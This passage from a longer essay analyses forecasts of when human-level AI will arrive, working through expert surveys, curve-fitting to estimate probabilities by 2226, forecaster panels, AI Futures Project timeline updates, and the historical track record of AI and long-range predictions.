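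In the newer surveys, respondents gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had included in 2016, but an earlier date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires a machine to do all of them. These shifts are compatible because the date for HLMI depends on the hardest tasks, not the typical one. But they suggest that respondents answer the HLMI question from a general sense of AI progress rather than working it out task by task.

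For the latest round, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in 2023 at six leading AI venues. It received 2,052 responses, about 10 percent, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The results could be quite different if the 90 percent who didn't respond hold different views. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues compared response rates across groups of researchers and found that most were similar. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the people who answered within each group think like those who didn't.

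The survey's known biases could make its dates too early or too late. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, which would make the dates too early. But the researchers who ran the survey think it includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, company researchers were the less sceptical group, so including more of them would probably have made the dates earlier.

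In the first three surveys, respondents who earned their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who earned theirs in North America. Both groups read the same journals and go to the same conferences, so the gap probably reflects background attitudes as much as knowledge of AI.

### Two ways to ask the same question

In the 2023 survey, half of the respondents gave the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. The two methods produced different curves for HLMI, though they would roughly agree if people had a definite forecast in mind. According to Adamczewski, the median answer from those asked for a year was a 50 percent chance of HLMI within 20 years. Those asked for probabilities typically gave it a 30 percent chance within 20 years and a 50 percent chance only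 within 40.

One possible reason is that asking when HLMI will be 90 percent likely seems to assume that it eventually will be, while someone asked about the next ten years can answer zero. In any case, many respondents evidently don't have a settled view for the survey to record. Adamczewski mentions that expert opinion may be "undefined or unstable", and he combines the results from the two versions because a forecast needs some input.

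The unexplained difference between HLMI and FAOL is even larger. Grace and colleagues point out that the FAOL question came at the end of a series. Respondents first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimated when that would happen. Someone who has just considered how a machine would do a midwife's job will probably give a later date for "all occupations" than someone who goes straight to "every task". The FAOL answers may be more reliable because respondents had considered some hard cases, but thinking about the single hardest job could also make their dates too late.

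The later dates get much less attention. Adamczewski looked at 20 academic articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. A reader who knows the survey from such articles is likely to think that researchers expect machines to match people around the middle of this century, although the same survey also supports a date in the next century.

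### From three answers to a curve

To turn each respondent's three answers into a curve, Grace and colleagues use a gamma distribution, which rises from zero and levels off near one. It has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points. Adamczewski found that a bad fit tends to match two of them and miss the third. In one of his examples, a respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent, which cut the chance of it taking longer from one in ten to about one in 5,000. Errors like this could distort a forecast about 2226, which depends on those late dates. But when Adamczewski used more flexible curves that pass through every point, the combined forecast hardly changed, because most of the individual fits were acceptable.

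Averaging years instead of probabilities would not work. Among respondents who were asked when FAOL would have a 50 percent chance of happening, the median answer was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years. "Never" counts as 100 million years, so three such answers among the 380 or so people who probably got this version of the question would be enough to produce that mean. For a 90 percent chance, the mean was about a million years, which would take four such answers. If the published means follow the same convention, only about one respondent in a hundred thought FAOL would never become 90 percent likely, and the many others in the tail gave finite dates, often centuries away.

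### What the answers imply for 2226

We can estimate a probability for 2226 by drawing a curve through the survey's published points. In the combined forecast from 2023, the probability of HLMI reaches 10 percent in 2027 and 50 percent in 2047, which is 4 and 24 years after the survey. The probability of FAOL reaches 10 percent in 2037 and 50 percent in 2116, or after 14 and 93 years.

One common choice for waiting times is the log-normal curve, which treats the logarithm of the wait as following a bell curve. The chance that the event happens within *t* years is

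*F*(*t*) = Φ((ln *t* − ln *m*) / *σ*)

where *m* is the median wait, *σ* measures how spread out the possible waits are, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The 10 percent point of a bell curve is 1.28 standard deviations below its middle. For HLMI, *σ* is therefore (ln 24 − ln 4) / 1.28, or 1.40. The year 2226 is 203 years after the survey, and (ln 203 − ln 24) / 1.40 is 1.53. About 94 percent of a bell curve lies below that value. For FAOL, the same steps with 14 and 93 years give a *σ* of 1.48 and a chance of 70 percent.

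A single gamma curve through the same two points is more optimistic. For both HLMI and FAOL, it is almost identical to assuming the same chance of success every year, so it is easy to check by hand. The chance that HLMI still hasn't arrived halves about every 24 years, so after 203 years, or more than eight halvings, it is less than 1 percent. The chance that FAOL still hasn't arrived halves about every 93 years. After just over two halvings it is 22 percent, so the chance of FAOL by 2226 is 78 percent.

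The survey's combined forecast averages many different gamma curves and doesn't have the shape of any one of them. Its later points are a good test of the two shortcuts. For HLMI, the forecast reaches 80 percent in 2110, when the log-normal curve gives 82 percent. For FAOL, it reaches 80 percent only in 2843, when the log-normal curve gives 93 percent and the gamma curve more than 99, both far too high. A log-normal curve drawn through the 50 and 80 percent points instead gives 92 percent for HLMI and 62 percent for FAOL by 2226.

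| Curve | HLMI by 2226 | FAOL by 2226 |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma through the 10% and 50% points | over 99% | 78% |
| Log-normal through the 10% and 50% points | 94% | 70% |
| Log-normal through the 50% and 80% points | 92% | 62% |

The bottom row is probably the best of the three for this purpose because it is based on the latest information about the tail. Its FAOL value lies between two known points, but its HLMI value requires extending the curve more than a century past the last known point.

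Changing the curve moves the HLMI figure by about 8 percentage points and the FAOL figure by 16. Asking about occupations (FAOL) instead of tasks (HLMI) moves the result by 22 to 30 points, depending on the curve. Since the two questions describe nearly the same event, the largest uncertainty about 2226 in these data comes from how people react to the wording, and collecting more answers would not reduce it.

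Updating to the December 2024 medians raises the chances by 2226 only slightly, by 2 to 5 percentage points, if the log-normal curves keep their shape. New rounds of the survey are much more useful for forecasting 2040 than 2226.

The 62 percent average may also be far from most respondents' own estimates. Adamczewski found that the probabilities they gave for FAOL by 2080 and 2100 mostly clustered near zero or near 100 percent. For 2200, the median probability was higher than the mean. When he pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, the middle half of respondents ranged from 25 to 100 percent for 2103, so many of them would put the chance by 2226 close to 100 percent.

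Even the first survey supports this. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 answers, gives median waits for FAOL of 50 years for a 10 percent chance, 100 years for 50 percent and 200 years for 90 percent. The typical respondent therefore thought FAOL was 90 percent likely by 2216, ten years before the deadline, even though no language model could hold a sensible conversation at the time of the survey.

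### An expert panel and a crowd

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports answers given in April and May by the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happens. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, said 2047. AGI here means AI that does better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. This definition sets a higher standard of performance than most, but it doesn't require physical skills.

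The median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the panel gave an 80 percent chance. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore half of 80 percent, or about 40 percent. The overall chance reaches 50 percent some time after 2050, when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5 percent (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). These figures are rough because they multiply the typical answers to two questions, and different people may have given those answers. For 2226, the 80 percent matters far more than the date. The chance by 2226 can't be lower than the chance by 2100, so the panel's answer implies at least 80 percent, and more if some of the remaining 20 percent falls in the following 126 years.

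The panelists forecast whether they would agree that AGI exists, which is not quite the same as forecasting AGI. An expert might be sure that AGI will exist by 2060 and still doubt that most of her colleagues would call it that. LEAP has had trouble with this distinction before. *Introducing LEAP*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, led to a dispute over a question about how fast AI would develop by 2030. The institute had asked panelists what share of the panel would choose each description, but it presented the answers as probabilities. It changed the wording after readers objected. The average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to say that the "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI in 2030.

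The panel's experts also disagree widely. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 a quarter of them gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave 30 percent. The superforecasters' agreement with the experts deserves little extra weight, because the superforecasters underestimated recent progress by more than the experts did (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

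The dates are much earlier on Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who enters one. In late July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI system and October 2032 for the first general one. The weaker system has to pass several tests, including a reading puzzle, a school mathematics exam, a conversation with a judge and an old Atari game. The stronger one has to pass a two-hour conversation in which the judges try to catch it out, and assemble a complicated model car from instructions. The long conversation comes fairly close to a test of adaptability because the judges can bring up anything, but the assembly task doesn't, because a company could have its robots practise on model cars for a year.

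In the Cybernews poll described earlier, 22.3 percent of the researchers said that AGI already exists. Playtech reports that another 24.3 percent expected it within two years and 19.4 percent in three to five. In total, 66 percent thought that AGI already exists or will within five years. Yet 52.4 percent of the same researchers said AGI needs a fundamental discovery, so at least 18 percent must hold both views. They may expect the discovery very soon, or they may not have compared their answers to the two questions. The poll is of little use for predicting what AI will be like in 2226.

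A forecaster who expects AGI soon can still see a substantial chance that it comes much later. *My AI Opinions*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 percent chance by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. The post gives specific reasons why AGI might arrive shortly after 2034, such as a shortage of computing power or systems that never learn to remember properly. Its main reason for dates after 2045 is that the forecaster might be wrong about everything. Two extra centuries would help a great deal with a shortage of computing power but less with this general doubt, because a person who is wrong about everything could also be wrong about whether more time helps.

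### Dates that change with the season

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. The group has since moved its dates both earlier and later. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group now expected AI to be able to code autonomously in the early 2030s and had moved its date for superintelligence to 2034.

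By April the group's forecasts were moving back toward earlier dates. Its main milestone was then the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that the length of programming tasks AI systems can complete, which the research group METR measures by how long the tasks take people, was growing faster than they had assumed. They now thought it doubled about every four months, rather than every five and a half.

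In August the group added a method it preferred. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that nobody knows how long a task an AI would have to complete before it could replace programmers, or whether any length would be enough. They therefore also estimate *u*, how many times as fast engineers at AI companies work with AI as without it. They then work out how quickly *u* − 1 doubles and project it forward. In a hypothetical example where *u* is 1.5 now and *u* − 1 doubles every six months, engineers work twice as fast with AI as without it after six months, three times as fast after a year and five times as fast after eighteen months. The new method left the dates almost unchanged.

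On 5 November, METR published a report on Anthropic, where four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks. They concluded that Anthropic's AI was progressing roughly twice as fast as in previous years, though any figure between 1.3 and 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed the work down. A company with such AI would rather keep its AI researchers and no people than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029.

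Outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind this change. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data, saying they could help competitors. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know exactly how much. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that the task lengths behind such forecasts come from benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. He cites internal OpenAI figures showing that the length of real research tasks AI completes 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This objection matters for adaptability because untidy work is where unfamiliar situations come up.

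Within a year, the same group moved its forecast from 2027 to the early 2030s and back again, though for slightly different milestones. Forecasters should change their forecasts when the evidence changes, so these revisions are not a reason to ignore the group. But its dates depend heavily on a few months of data about programming and AI research. A machine could replace every AI researcher without being adaptable outside research, although it could presumably help to build one that was.

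### Those who expect a century or more

Several well-known people have named much longer waits. Most of them still don't contradict the forecast for 2226.

For *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), a book of interviews, Martin Ford asked leading figures in AI for the year by which AGI would have a 50 percent chance of existing. Eighteen people answered, with an average of 2099. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave the latest date, 2200. He had set out some of his reasons a year earlier in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. He argued that when people see a machine do something impressive, they assume it can do everything else that a person with the same ability could do. For example, a person who can describe a photograph of people playing frisbee can also tell you roughly how big a frisbee is and whether you can eat one.

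That argument has lost some of its force, because a language model can answer the question about eating a frisbee. It still applies to adaptability, because a high score on familiar tasks may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. The most famous sceptic on Ford's list gave even odds of AGI by 2200, which is 26 years before the deadline, so that forecast implies slightly better than even odds by 2226.

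Robin Hanson's estimate of two to four centuries is a more serious challenge. He asked experienced researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their own part of AI had covered in the past twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10 percent, and most had not noticed any acceleration. At those rates, the whole distance would take two to four centuries. Counting from 2017, when he gave IEEE Spectrum these figures, that means between 2217 and 2417, and most of that range falls after the deadline.

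In 2023, Grace and colleagues put a very similar question to a much larger group, asking how much of the distance to human level their own area had covered since they started working in it. They then projected the same speed forward, and the median projection reached human level in 19 years. Sixty percent of respondents also thought that progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, and only 17 percent thought it had been slower. With these newer answers, Hanson's method no longer gives an estimate of centuries. He could reply that the median area is the wrong one to look at, because a machine can't match people at everything until the slowest area reaches human level. That is a good reply, but it would need evidence that some area is still moving as slowly as the researchers he asked thought theirs was.

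Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, has put the wait at "between a century and infinity". He gives no probabilities within that range, which could mean a machine in 2150 or none at all, so his forecast is hard to compare with the others. It rules out the next hundred years, which most of the survey respondents consider the most likely period, and only a success within that time could prove it wrong.

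Turing gave his long estimate in a BBC radio discussion in January 1952, when the mathematician Max Newman asked him about a contest in which a machine tries to pass for a person and the judges may ask anything. Newman supposed that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance. Turing agreed and said "at least 100 years". He gave no calculation for this minimum, which puts the earliest date at 2052. The contest is a better test of adaptability than most of the milestones that forecasters use today, because it doesn't limit the questions. Turing's forecast is also the only one of these that touches on unpredictability, because the judges would soon identify a machine whose answers they could predict.

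Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, never doubted that machines could match people in principle, but he used to think it would take hundreds of years. In a 2023 interview, he described how AI had reached one supposedly distant goal after another, first in chess, then in Go, and then in language. He no longer thought human-level AI was far away, and he found the change deeply upsetting.

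One person's change of mind is weak evidence about AI, and Hofstadter could have been right the first time. But his change of mind deserves some weight because he gave up the longer forecast in response to what machines did, even though his earlier work inclined him to keep it. He had spent his career arguing that thinking depends on analogy, the ability to see one situation as like another, which is very close to what a person uses in an unfamiliar place. He had good reasons to want this to be hard for machines.

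## How earlier forecasts of AI have fared

Hofstadter came to believe that he had expected human-level AI much too late, but the best-known forecasters of AI's first decades expected it too early. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote that "within twenty years" machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Mitchell dates the remark to 1960, though people usually cite it from Simon's book *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965). The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and machines still could not do work as ordinary as clearing a dinner table in either year.

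Simon had been too optimistic before. In a 1957 speech written with Allen Newell and discussed in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), he predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. It took forty, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. If Simon's forecast about work is wrong by the same factor of four, the machine he predicted will arrive between 2040 and 2045, very close to the latest survey median for HLMI. The match is a coincidence, but the calculation gives an idea of the size of the error.

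Other pioneers were just as confident. In 1961 Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, predicted something close to the robots of science fiction in 10 or 15 years. A few years later Marvin Minsky expected researchers to have "substantially solved" the problems of AI within a generation. According to Mitchell, official reviews in Britain and the United States were extremely negative in 1973, and funding fell sharply. Funding returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, programs in which engineers wrote down the rules that specialists follow. These often failed in new situations because the specialists also relied on common sense that nobody had written down, and the second boom ended largely because the systems couldn't adapt. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

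Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, asked whether people should adjust their own forecasts for patterns in earlier ones. That depends on whether the famous quotations are typical of what researchers thought at the time, and they probably aren't. In the early 1970s the computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed 63 researchers, whose median forecast for human-level AI was fifty years away, in the early 2020s. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares this with six public statements from before 1980, all of which gave less than thirty years. Michie seems to have offered no option between twenty and fifty years, so the real median may have been earlier. Even so, the people who were quoted were evidently the more optimistic ones. In more recent data too, AI Impacts (2015) found that surveys give dates about a decade later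 than voluntary public statements do. People who expect human-level AI soon usually have more reason to publicize their forecasts than people who expect a long wait.

### Always twenty years away

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested this on a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for a machine with human-like abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range. The joke had some truth in it. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33. Expert predictions often differed from one another by fifty years.

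They also tested a more cynical theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate how long the predictor would live for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those put AI's arrival within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-remembered finding, that experts predicted AI no better than anyone else, came from a misread spreadsheet. They had based it on how similar the two groups' dates were. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached the date, in which 62 entries were labelled "expert authority". An AI researcher who supported a date with a model or an argument therefore counted as a non-expert. Five people, including Rodney Brooks and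 the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

The groups no longer looked alike when Armstrong sorted the predictions by the predictor's field. People working specifically on AGI predicted it would arrive in 10 to 25 years in 54 percent of cases, compared with 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the median date in predictions made since 2000 as 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for the last group. The AGI researchers may know something the others don't, or people who already think AGI is close may be more likely to work on it. None of the three dates has passed, so the data can't show which group is more accurate.

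Armstrong and Sotala drew another conclusion that doesn't hold. They found that the 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 looked much like all the others, and suspected that the newer predictions would fail for similar reasons. AI Impacts objects that the failures are a biased sample, because short-range predictions come due sooner. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty. By the end of 2010, six of the twelve predictions have failed. Ten-year predictions make up half of those failures but only a third of the total. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter time frames than the rest, even if people's forecasting habits haven't changed.

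More worryingly, predictions made before and after 2000 give very similar waits for AI. This could mean that forecasters learned nothing in the intervening years, but not necessarily. Someone who thinks AI has the same chance of arriving every year would expect the same wait in 2010 as in 1990.

### Too slow, and too fast

In recent years many forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve. Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of its members. He predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and would not reach 97 percent until 2030. The best score was 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

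The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 were further off. Their median date for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a solution to one of those problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians have not validated the proof, and doing so may take several years. Todd had given such a result a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, in a July 2025 forecast that the psychologist Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

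Todd finds that the leaders of AI companies made the most accurate forecasts over these 18 months. They were slightly too optimistic, and a good rule of thumb was that anything they promised in six months would take six to eighteen. Superforecasters and the general public were the least accurate. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

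Eighteen months is a short time, and these misses are closer to one wrong guess than to a dozen independent ones. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd, like many others, guessed somewhere between the old trend and the new one. The new one continued, so everyone who had guessed this way missed in the same direction on one measure after another.

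The result also depends on when the forecasts are scored. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* concluded that the median forecasts for that year were mostly about right on tests of AI research skills, and that forecasters as a group had little reason to change their views. It also warns that a jump in benchmark scores doesn't refute everyone who expects human-level AI to take a long time, since some may expect this because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it, rather than because they expect scores to rise slowly.

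Optimistic forecasts have failed too. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several, including Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single person in 2025, and a programmer's offer to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of the year. Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. If the September proof turns out to be correct, his forecast was less than a year too early, while the surveyed researchers predicted a date 28 years too late.

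In early 2026, AI Futures Project graded its own optimistic scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, comparing actual with predicted progress on each measure. Overall, progress ran at about 65 percent of the predicted speed. Averaging all 15 predictions separately would have given 75 percent, but seven of them were about computing power, so the group averaged by category. Forecasters who grade themselves can make such choices in their own favour, but this one lowered the group's score. The group also admitted that a graph published with the scenario had contained an error. The length of programming tasks AI could complete was growing at 0.66 times the speed shown on that graph, and at 1.04 times the speed a correct graph would have shown.

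Most of the scenario's descriptions held up, such as AI agents that were impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. However, it overestimated the leading company's advantage over its rivals, which it put at three to nine months. The group now thinks the real lead was two months at most.

At 65 percent of the predicted speed, the scenario's transition from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected the transition slightly later because it thought computing power and the number of researchers would grow more slowly. By Todd's account, the pace has since risen to between 70 and 90 percent of the predicted speed, which makes the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. The scenario was not quite a forecast, though. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that its dates were close to Kokotajlo's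 median when the writing began, and that the group accepted a lower chance of being right in exchange for detail.

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027: score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Survey of forecasters: the same test, end of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
| AI 2027: OpenAI's yearly revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| AI 2027: largest AI company's yearly revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
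| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |

Forecasters have tended to expect progress too late in text, code and mathematics and too early in the physical world. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* found that, five and a half years after the organization's first survey, AI had progressed faster than respondents expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in robotics and game playing. Forecasts for driverless cars were too early. Mitchell quotes Musk's 2019 promise of more than a million fully self-driving cars within a year, and several carmakers had predicted them by 2020. These errors suggest that forecasts of AI matching human physical adaptability may also be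 too early.

Even good forecasters become less accurate the further ahead they predict. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote an imagined history of the next five years, and *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) assesses its predictions for the first three. Of 35 predictions, 19 were right, 9 were partly right or ambiguous, and 7 were wrong. One of the nine predictions for 2022 was wrong, as were one of the ten for 2023 and five of the sixteen for 2024.

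### Why the dates go wrong

Mitchell blames overconfident forecasts on four fallacies. One is to assume that success in a narrow area is a first step towards general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quoted his brother, who compared this to a monkey that climbs a tree and believes it is on the way to the moon. Another is to assume that what is easy for people is easy for machines. It proved easier to get a computer to do well on an intelligence test than to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. A third comes from the names researchers give their work. If a programmer calls part of a program "UNDERSTAND", he may come to believe that it understands, and a test named after reading comprehension leads to headlines about machines that read better than people. The last is the assumption, discussed earlier, that intelligence is all in the brain.

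These fallacies explain Simon's forecast and those about driverless cars well. They explain the past two years less well, because they usually lead people to expect AI too soon. One of Mitchell's examples of a false first step was the claim that GPT-3 was a step toward general intelligence. GPT-3's successors have since begun to solve open problems in mathematics, which makes the example less convincing. But her point about easy and hard things also applies in reverse. People find research mathematics extremely hard, which may be why so many researchers thought machines were decades away from doing it.

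Knowing how to build AI is also a different skill from knowing when somebody will build it. Armstrong and Sotala write that experts judge well when a task repeats, it breaks down into parts, feedback comes quickly, and errors are expected. Only the last of these conditions clearly favours people predicting AI. A weather forecaster learns whether she was right the next morning, but a researcher who predicts AI in twenty years has to wait until near the end of her career. Yet superforecasters, who have had far more practice and feedback, did worse than the experts in Todd's scoring, so forecasting skill isn't enough without knowledge of the field.

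Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish hard work from insight. People can estimate fairly well how long a large project will take if it needs only money and effort, but no one can say when a mathematician will think of the idea that proves the Riemann hypothesis. Forecasts based on computing power treat AI as a matter of effort, which is justified only if no new ideas are needed. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) later examined five famous predictions and concluded that experts tend to be overconfident and that explicit models do better than their judgement. Explicit models can still be wrong, as the biological anchors showed.

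Forecasters also have an incentive to predict that AI is about twenty years away, which is near enough to make their work sound important and too far off for them to be embarrassed if they are wrong. AI Impacts thinks the evidence that people choose their dates for this reason is weak. Company leaders have a clearer motive, since optimism attracts investors. Their forecasts came closest in Todd's scoring, which could mean that they knew more, or only that optimists look well informed whenever progress is fast. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the companies whose future they predict, and warn that too few AI forecasts have reached their target dates to tell whose probabilities can be trusted.

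The last source of error is arithmetic. Todd admits that he misread steady progress on scores that can't go above 100 percent. If progress is steady in the relevant sense, he points out, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large as one from 10 to 20, not one from 10 to 12. Doubling can't continue past 100, so it is better to think in odds, the ratio of problems solved to problems missed. Suppose a model's odds start at 2 to 98 and quadruple every six months. Its scores will then be roughly

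2%, 8%, 25%, 57%, 84%, 95%

Someone who has seen only the first two scores and extends them in a straight line will expect a final score of about 30 percent instead of 95. These numbers are invented, but the error is nearly the size of Todd's on FrontierMath. Near the top of the scale, the same mistake makes the forecast too high. Someone who has watched a score climb from 57 to 84 percent will expect the next gain to be just as large, but it will be only 11 points.

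### From 25 years to 200

All of these forecasts covered a few decades at most. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence about forecasts of ten years or more in any field and found little to learn from it. The longest forecasts he quotes cover 36 years. Many forecasts were too vague to score. For example, it is unclear whether a program that can only pass IQ tests would fulfil a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, so nobody can tell whether someone who was right half the time had been confident or guessing. There was usually no simple rule to compare the forecasts with, which makes it hard to tell whether accurate ones reflected skill or easy questions. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, even the organisers of the best-known exercises never checked the results, so forecasters probably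 had little incentive to be careful.

The best study he knew of was still waiting for its long-range answers. They arrived in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Participants estimated how likely various countries were to declare that they had nuclear weapons, and, in 1997, how likely borders were to change. For each forecast the penalty is

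(*f* − *x*)²

where *f* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90 percent costs 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and anyone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057, where lower is better. The specialists also beat a rule based on how often such changes turned out to occur, a figure nobody could have known at the time. On borders, the two groups scored about the same, at 0.097 and 0.092. So people can sometimes forecast accurately 25 years ahead, but expertise helps on only some subjects.

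The evidence is thin. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, they answered in a hurry, and Tetlock and colleagues call it surprising that the study found anything worth publishing. They had also chosen slow-moving subjects, unlike AI, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Errors grew as forecasts reached further ahead, two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. If the fitted lines continued, non-experts would do no better than someone who always says 50 percent once forecasts reached about a century ahead for nuclear weapons, and less than half a century ahead for borders. The lines can't be trusted that far, partly because more countries change over longer periods, which in itself raises errors. Still, a forecast for 2226 extends eight times as far ahead as the longest one scored in the study. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use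 a nuclear weapon in combat within a hundred years, which may not be settled until 2097.

One of their points can improve a very long forecast even when there is no track record to consult. People tend to underestimate how fast small yearly chances add up, both for the arrival of AI and for the risk that research stops for good. A forecaster who gives human-level AI only a 30 percent chance by 2226 is implying an average chance of less than a fifth of a percent a year. She may have good reasons, but she should check that she believes the yearly figure too.

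Past errors cast less doubt on a forecast for 2226 than on one for 2035, because most of the known errors are small compared with two centuries. If Simon's twenty-year forecast was too short by a factor of ten, the machine he predicted would arrive in 2160 or 2165, about sixty years before 2226. The longer horizon allows for errors in timing, but it doesn't answer the objection that such a machine will never be built.

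## Why the claim is hard to test

The long deadline allows for errors in timing, but it also makes the forecast very hard to test. A suitable machine could confirm the claim at any time before the end of 2226, but nothing can refute it until then. Even then, a refutation would be incomplete, because the claim is only that such a machine exists somewhere, and disproving it would mean ruling out one that some government had kept secret.

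### One result, two forecasters

Suppose one forecaster gives the claim a 94 percent chance and another gives it 70 percent, two of the figures estimated earlier from the researchers' survey answers. If the event happens, the result favours the first forecaster by 0.94 / 0.70, or 1.34 to 1. Someone who had thought each forecast equally likely to be the better one would now give the first a 57 percent chance, up only slightly from 50 percent. If the event doesn't happen, the result favours the second forecaster by 0.30 / 0.06, or 5 to 1. That is much stronger evidence, but it would come only after two centuries, and almost certainly nobody now alive will see it.

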